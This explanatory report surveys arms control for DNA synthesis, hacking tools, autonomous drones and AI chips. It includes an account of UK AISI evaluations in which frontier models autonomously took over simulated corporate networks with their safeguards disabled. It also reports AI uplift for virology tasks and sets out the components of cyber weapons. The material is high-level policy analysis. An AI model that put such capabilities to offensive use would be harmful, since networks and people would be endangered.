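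National rules can have some effect abroad without a treaty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that US conditions for market access could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening for commercial reasons. At least one German supplier has started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Governments outside the Australia Group came to use its lists in a similar way, but here the pressure comes from customers, so it would not affect a supplier with no American customers.

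### Is DNA or skill the harder part?

Screening can stop only people who could use the DNA but don't already have it. Stricter controls would add little protection if hardly anyone has the skill to make a virus, but if AI can supply that skill, obtaining the DNA may become one of the last obstacles.

OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on written questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures, according to a 2025 preprint cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). This suggests that AI models already contain extensive knowledge of laboratory work, but answering questions correctly does not show an ability to do that work.

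In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether access to AI models helps novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five.

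Neither AI nor two months in a laboratory turned the novices into virologists. But so few participants completed the whole sequence of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. IFP reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, so AI may have helped, but too little or too unevenly to get people through the whole sequence. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which co-funded the trial, predicted that it would probably be the last of its kind to find no effect.

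The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot would help only a little. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could remove that obstacle. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

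Automation may also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. OpenAI and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the ingredient cost of a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the equipment running, and producing a harmless protein is much simpler than making a virus. Companies that run such laboratories for outside customers see their customers' requests, so they could screen them much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

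Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of skilled individuals could already make infectious viruses from commercial DNA. If he is right, access to DNA is a real limit for them, and screening is most useful for preventing misuse by this group. Screening would matter more if AI increased their number.

Skilled people are also the most likely to have an employer and a publication record that would pass a customer check, and some do not need a supplier. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. His job gave him access to live anthrax, so he would not have needed to order DNA.

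## Controlling hacking tools and software vulnerabilities

A hacking tool can pass from its author to a customer on another continent in seconds, often without going through a supplier that officials could regulate. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, must be made by a machine and is usually shipped to the buyer.

### What a cyber weapon consists of

An attacker needs four things to break into a computer network. The first is knowledge of a flaw in the target's software. A flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no time to fix it. The second is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the computer do something its owner never intended. The third is access, meaning a route to the target such as a stolen password or a server exposed to the internet. The fourth is an operator who chooses targets, moves from machine to machine and adapts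 when something fails.

Customs officers can see almost none of the hacking tools and software vulnerabilities that cross borders, because an expert can memorize a flaw and an exploit is a small file that anyone can encrypt and send. Inspectors at a military hacking unit would do little better, because they would find much the same computers and test networks as at a firm that checks its clients' security. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* reports that experts have never agreed on a definition of a cyber weapon, partly because many tools become weapons only when someone uses them in a certain way.

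Inspection could also ruin a state's zero-days, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. A rival that is shown the zero-days can fix the flaws or start using them itself. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between verification and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A stock check would not reveal a stolen copy either. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept an exploit, later known as EternalBlue, for Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

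New exploits can be very expensive. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised payments of $5 million to $7 million for exploits that could break into an iPhone. Until recently, the shortage of people with the necessary skills limited who had the best tools more than any treaty did.

### The encryption precedent

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the Cold War its main users were armies and spies, and US law classed strong encryption as a munition. By the early 1990s banks and software firms needed it too, but exporting it still required a State Department licence. US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

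Officials controlled encryption largely by its strength. Firms could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

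Stronger encryption software was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released one such program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules also had a gap for printed code. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but refused to license a disk with the same code on it. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

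Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, sued the government, arguing that source code is speech. A federal appeals court agreed with him in May 1999 but withdrew the opinion when it decided to rehear the case. A second appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules. The courts put heavy pressure on the government but never issued a final ruling against the controls.

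By then the government had largely relaxed its controls. In January 2000 it allowed firms to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials. Commercial pressure probably mattered as much as the lawsuits. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers.

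The controls did have an effect, because large software firms had to follow them. For years browser makers shipped versions with weakened encryption abroad, which left ordinary users less secure, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys that programmers had added to satisfy the export rules of the 1990s.

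### Wassenaar's rule on intrusion software

In 2010, reports that repressive governments were using surveillance technology, some of it from European firms, revived interest in export controls. France and Britain took the lead, and in 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list. The term means software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to extract data, alter data, or make the computer run outside instructions.

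The rule requires a licence for the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, but not for the intrusion software itself, so that a person who crosses a border with an infected phone does not need one. It also covers "technology" for developing intrusion software, which can include technical know-how sent by email.

Security researchers objected when the US government proposed its own version of the controls in May 2015. The software that firms use to test a client's defences breaks in and takes control, so it fits the definition as well as spyware does. US officials also indicated that they might use the rule to regulate trade in zero-days. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the software's maker, who may be in another country, exactly how to exploit it. Under the proposal, the researcher might have needed a licence to do so, leaving users exposed while the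 application was pending.

The rule had already begun to affect lawful work elsewhere. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications of moving the results across borders. Researchers at the contest were to demonstrate new software flaws so that makers could fix them. The Stimson Center blames the dispute partly on officials' failure to consult technical experts, and possibly on poor coordination between the US departments that negotiated the control and those that had to apply it.

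The United States dropped its draft and went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) and cyber incident response (sharing information to deal with an attack) from the controls on technology. US controls took effect only in March 2022, with a broad exemption for cybersecurity work.

These exemptions depend on purpose, much like the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological treaties. They removed the worst burden on researchers, but the same technical file can be a bug report or part of a weapon, so a licensing officer has to judge it by who is sending it, to whom and why.

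It is hard to say whether the control has reduced the spread of spyware. Stimson Center cites a statistical study of arms imports that found Wassenaar had a limited effect on build-ups of conventional weapons, but the study did not measure trade in hacking tools. Italy revoked the spyware firm Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a German group that had by then shut down, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. These enforcement cases suggest that the control can hurt a firm that has offices, staff and invoices in a country willing to enforce it.

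Governments can also license sales of tools that are then misused. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies its lists, and its defence ministry licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. Several buyers used Pegasus against journalists and political opponents. Wassenaar members do not have to consider human rights when deciding on a licence, although the European Union added such considerations to its own rules in 2021. If one member refuses a sale, another may still approve it, and for sensitive goods it need only notify the others within 60 days.

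Updating the list has also become harder. Switzerland proposed controls on another surveillance tool in early 2024, but experts doubted that members would reach consensus while Russia was blocking new entries.

### From tools to vendors

Governments have since tried to influence the firms that sell hacking tools and the agencies that buy them. This avoids having to define a weapon, and spyware vendors are easier to find than code because they have owners, bank accounts and sales staff. They also need customers to trust them to provide updates for years.

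Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, a term that includes spyware and hacking for hire. The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended its second conference, in Paris in April 2025. The conference produced a code of practice for how states regulate, buy and use these tools. At first 21 governments supported it, and Lawfare later put the number at 25. Israel, where the spyware company NSO is based, was not among them.

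The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is "voluntary and non-binding". A government that breaks it faces no penalty, so any effect has to come through national laws and purchasing rules. Government buyers could have considerable influence over firms that sell mainly to states, since those firms have few other customers. But governments that want spyware for domestic repression have little reason to sign, and vendors can keep selling to them. In April 2025, participants were already worried about getting the industry to cooperate, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (2025). The organisers have since consulted on a second code, for the companies.

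The United States has imposed legally binding restrictions on commercial spyware. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending the firm US technology without a licence. In 2023 President Biden prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security or human rights risks. The State Department announced visa bans for people involved in spyware abuse in February 2024 and applied them to 13 people that April. In March 2024 the Treasury froze any US assets of Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and of two people connected with it, and prohibited Americans from doing business with them.

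These measures work without a treaty or inspectors because the United States controls access to its own banks, technology and territory. They raise a vendor's costs even if it never sells to an American. NSO's finances worsened after its listing, although lawsuits and bad publicity hurt it at the same time. But the measures have limits. The security firm Recorded Future saw known server activity for the Predator spyware fall after the 2024 sanctions and the exposure of its network, then found new servers within months. Sanctions also depend on the government in office, and in December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list.

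Companies can also act through private lawsuits. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO over the hacking of about 1,400 users' devices. A California jury awarded WhatsApp roughly $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The case concerned what NSO had done to WhatsApp's service, so WhatsApp did not have to prove that Pegasus was a weapon.

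The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001, requires parties to criminalise the sale of tools designed mainly for hacking offences if the seller intends them to be used that way. It protects authorised testing. Police can search a suspect's computer for evidence of intent, which customs officers cannot do. But if the suspect lives abroad, police need that country's help, and some governments protect hackers who attack only foreigners.

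### Rules for states

Most of these penalties target firms and individuals, but the most capable attackers often work for governments. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report vulnerabilities.

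From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group open to all states discussed how to apply the norms. In their final report, adopted by consensus in July 2025, members agreed to replace the group with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, starting in 2026. The forum gives states a regular place to share information and arrange help for countries with weak defences. It decides by consensus and cannot investigate or punish anyone.

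Before anyone can enforce a norm, they have to establish who broke it. Attackers can route operations through hacked computers in other countries, and intelligence agencies that trace an attack may not want to reveal how. Some researchers have proposed an independent international group to examine the evidence, but the Stimson Center says the idea has not gained wide political support.

States can sometimes identify an attacker anyway, but doing so has limited consequences. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. The attack also cut remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia, which had endorsed the UN norms. The norms gave other governments an agreed standard to cite but did not prevent the attack.

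Like Vaynman and Volpe, the Stimson Center favours rules for behaviour where the technology is hard to control, and prefers several narrow agreements to one general treaty. This seems sensible for cyber weapons, because investigators can study damage to a hospital or power grid without listing every tool that might have caused it. But such rules deter only attackers who expect to be identified and punished.

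### AI and the price of an attack

All these measures have relied partly on a shortage of skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been measuring how quickly AI could ease that shortage.

One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps across ten runs, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI published results for a later version in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On 1 December it published results for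 newer OpenAI models on a harder network, "Zero Energy".

| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
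| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six could be luck, since there were only ten runs. But the later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance.

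The first two networks were easy targets. Nobody was defending them, the model began with network access, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had much stronger security, including automated protection on its computers, and AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

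GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay a human expert for less than two hours' work. These figures cover only the cost of running the models, but they suggest that a skilled operator, once among the scarcest ingredients of a cyber weapon, could become one of the least expensive.

AISI's test still left out important obstacles. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and that one set of Windows protections was off. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at first. The result is therefore much better evidence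 of what a model can do inside a network than of how easily it can get in.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, since many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

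Other tests also suggest that AI is making software flaws easier to find and exploit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model also discovered and used two zero-days during one of the company's own evaluations. OpenAI benefits commercially when its models look capable, but these findings agree with AISI's.

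If buyers can produce their own exploits, sanctions on spyware vendors will matter less. For now, though, many of those buyers would depend on AI developers that keep their models on their own servers. These developers can refuse dangerous requests, and a government can order them to cut off access. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the United States briefly did this with Mythos in June 2026. This gives officials a chokepoint they never had for exploits, but Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

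## Autonomous weapons built from commercial drones and software

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone switches it on, its sensors and a stored description of the target determine what it hits, so the operator may not know when or where it will strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers onto a target by remote control is not autonomous.

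The two kinds of drone can share almost every part. The table gives rough 2025 retail prices for the main ingredients of a small drone. The third column refers to the Wassenaar Arrangement's general control list, and the last column refers to the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan use to keep goods out of Russian weapons.

| Ingredient | Rough price | On Wassenaar's list? | On the high-priority list for Russia? |
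|---|---|---|---|
| Small airframe | $20–60 | No | Yes, as an aircraft part |
| Four electric motors | $50–100 | No | No |
| Daylight camera | $15–40 | No | Yes |
| Small processor board | $15–250 | No, far below the thresholds | Yes |
| Vision software | Free | No, published software is exempt | No, the list covers only goods |

Together these cost between $100 and $450, not including the battery, radio and explosive. Explosives are the only ingredient that most governments license closely. The Wassenaar Arrangement lists drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts, but most small attack drones run out of battery sooner.

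China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, so its export controls could limit supply. Since 2023 it has required export licences for certain drones, engines and infrared cameras, and in 2024 it prohibited exports of any civilian drone for military use. Chinese parts have still reached both armies in Ukraine.

Free vision software can find a vehicle or a person in a camera image. It is much harder to tell a soldier from a civilian, or to notice that a soldier is surrendering. An army that wants to obey the laws of war therefore needs good training data and a lot of testing, while a group that doesn't care whom it kills can skip both. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals, according to A News.

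### Sanctions on common electronics

Russia provides the best evidence on whether governments can withhold such parts. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Officials matched parts recovered from wreckage to customs codes, and by February 2024 their shared list of high-priority codes had 50 entries. The top tier is four codes for integrated circuits, which cover chips in both household appliances and missiles.

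Exporters are supposed to check buyers of these goods more carefully. EU firms must also forbid resale to Russia in their contracts. But the industry sells about a trillion chips a year, often through several distributors, so a missile factory can get enough chips from sales too small for any customs service to notice.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers reconstruct its imports from other countries' records and from customs entries sold by data firms. Using these sources, the Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the sanctions.

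The goods began reaching Russia through other countries. The *New York Times* reported that Armenia imported 515 percent more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and sent 97 percent of such products on to Russia. China soon became a far larger source. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment calculated that China's share of Russia's high-priority imports rose from 32 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in 2023. The United States threatened in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that financed such sales, and Chinese shipments fell over the following months. Banks are easier to pressure than chip traders because there are fewer of them and most need access to dollars.

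The sanctions had a clearer effect on prices. A 2025 study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. Import figures in dollars therefore understate how much the sanctions reduced Russia's supply. If Russia paid 50 percent more for each item, for example, a 10 percent fall in spending would mean 40 percent fewer items. But some of the price rise may reflect better models or false invoices, so it can't be used to reliably estimate how many chips Russia was unable to buy.

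The extra cost has lasted much longer than the methamphetamine price spike of 1995. But an 87 percent surcharge on $100 of electronics adds only $87 to a long-range attack drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 such drones launched by Russia in July 2025 alone. Russia might have built more without the sanctions, but it still built a great many.

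Sanctions would do even less against a small group that buys hobby parts in its own country, because those purchases don't cross a border and so no customs code applies.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing rules for finished autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocols of this 1980 treaty ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

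From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's general description beforehand.

The draft would ban some uses of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. States could not direct these weapons at civilians, or use any that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. They should not build, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in the smallest quantity needed for training and countermeasures.

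For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to switch the weapon off in time, and its software should not be able to significantly change the mission without human intervention.

These bans mostly restate existing law, since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The limits on time, area and targets would add more, but the draft says only that states "should" adopt them. It also requires no declarations or inspections. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and could choose to share its review methods with others.

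The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia and the United States were among those that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those deletions matter because investigators checking compliance would need traceable records to establish who or what chose a target.

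The UN General Assembly has pressed for faster work through non-binding resolutions. In November 2023, 164 states backed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the parties to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

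Governments took three competing timetables into the CCW's review conference that November:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, as Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported.
- Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
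- The United States suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports. After hours of argument over wording, the conference chose a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegates would not accept it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

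A binding protocol is still possible in 2028, but any one party can block it. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and it wants each state to decide for itself what human control means.

### A setting in the software

Even if all 128 parties agreed to a protocol, they would struggle to tell whether the others were obeying it. Suppose an operator selects a tank on a screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone follows the tank by camera for the last few hundred metres. Because a person selected the target, the drone seems to fall outside the draft definition. If the operator tells the drone to attack the first tank it finds, the drone falls inside the definition. The airframe, camera, processor and recognition software can be identical, and the only difference may be one setting.

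Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no test comparable to the physical measurements used in nuclear verification. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz also argue that methods for interpreting AI models are too immature to settle a dispute. Better methods would help show what a model can recognise, but not whether a weapon needs an operator's approval to attack, because a model that recognises tanks works equally well either way.

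Even if inspectors read all the code on one drone, its owner could load different code onto the whole fleet the next day. Through repeated inspections, a rival could also learn which targets the drone looks for and how to fool it. Few armies would accept that, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

An inspector can sometimes rule out human supervision in flight by examining a drone's hardware. A drone found armed and ready with no radio receiver cannot wait for an operator's approval. But finding a receiver would not show that an operator supervises the drone, because its software may ignore the radio.

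In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to investigate attacks without exposing military secrets. Each weapon would record the operator's decision and the data behind it. The state would keep the record secret but deposit a digital fingerprint of it, so that any later change could be detected. If another government alleged an unlawful attack, the state could reveal the record of that attack alone. The scheme would protect secrets well and let an innocent state clear itself. It would do little to catch a state that left some attacks unrecorded, unless investigators could tie the wreckage to a particular weapon.

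In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer said it needed an operator's decision to strike. The panel's report did not establish that any particular attack had been autonomous.

### Have narrow bans held?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that states cannot realistically ban all military AI, because it is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, but they think states may be able to ban some specific uses. In their survey of past attempts, arms control depended on whether states wanted it and whether it was feasible. They describe the first as a matter of weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Control is more feasible when the rule is simple,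 states can follow it in wartime, others can verify that they do, and few countries have to cooperate.

The best precedent for supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons is the 1995 CCW protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. It has worked very well so far. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, stresses that states banned these lasers before they were widely used, and wants them to do the same with autonomous weapons. By contrast, early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed when commanders found them impractical.

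Armies arguably gave up very little with blinding lasers, since they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons and already had many other ways to disable a soldier. Scharre and Lamberth accept much of this. They call military value the most important factor in whether states want control, and say that most successful bans have covered weapons that were not especially effective. But they think it is too simple to say that states never give up useful weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up useful missiles in 1987, though that agreement needed only two governments, and inspectors could count the missiles destroyed. Because drone parts are so cheap, an agreement on autonomous weapons would need many more governments.

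Autonomy is also proving useful in war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance could raise the hit rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, mainly because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link. A drone can gain much of this accuracy even when a person chooses the target, so armies would lose less from a ban on letting software choose targets than from a ban on autonomy in general. The narrower ban is therefore more realistic, but armies could break it by changing one setting.

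There may still be time for a preventive ban. Activists quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used.

The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be simple to state, but the draft did not include one when Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* assessed it in 2025, and the December version still has none. It would also be harder to police than the ban on blinding lasers, because doctors can recognise a laser injury to the eye, but a drone victim's wounds are the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

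Nuclear command is a narrower case in which only nine states have to cooperate. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). A year earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some nuclear powers thus seem more willing to accept the principle in their own statements than in a resolution written by others.

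Supporters of a wider ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the states that block such a ban, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It still greatly reduced the trade in mines, but several European members have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026).

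## Monitoring AI chips and large training runs

The most advanced AI chips are the ingredient of biological, cyber and AI weapons most like enriched uranium, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of them, at tens of thousands of dollars each, working together for months. An attack drone, however, can run on a processor that costs $15.

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with its servers and cooling, draws about 150 megawatts, more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes.

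AI chips differ from plutonium in their numbers and uses. Nvidia sells millions of them a year, mostly to firms with ordinary commercial purposes, and the same cluster can work on drug discovery one month and hacking the next. Training runs don't use up the chips, and the chips emit no radiation for a detector to find. An inspector can estimate how many bombs a state could build from its stock of plutonium, but can estimate only how much computation the chips could perform from a stock of chips.

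That is still enough to calculate a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. If a run needs C operations and lasts t seconds, and each chip can do p operations a second but achieves only a share u of that in practice, the number of chips required is

N = C / (p × u × t)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The table assumes developers achieve 40 percent of that rate.

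| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A government that hid 3,200 H100s for three months could do about half as much training. The chips would cost roughly $100 million and draw about 5 megawatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. Newer chips are faster, so the government would need fewer.

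### What the United States controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules cover chips made in Taiwan because it claims authority over foreign goods produced with American technology. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by autumn 2026 exporters needed licences to ship chips to about 40 countries and to any firm headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that firm operated.

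These rules governed where the chips went, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping firms from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments. It leaves US controls as follows:

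| Transaction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most advanced chips to China, or to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China | Licence required, decided case by case and subject to conditions |
| Chips for a data centre, in any country, that sells large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China or other embargoed countries | Licence required, decided case by case |
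| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale |
| Chips to the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, unless only preapproved entities are involved |
| Trained model weights | The specific control written in January 2025 is gone |

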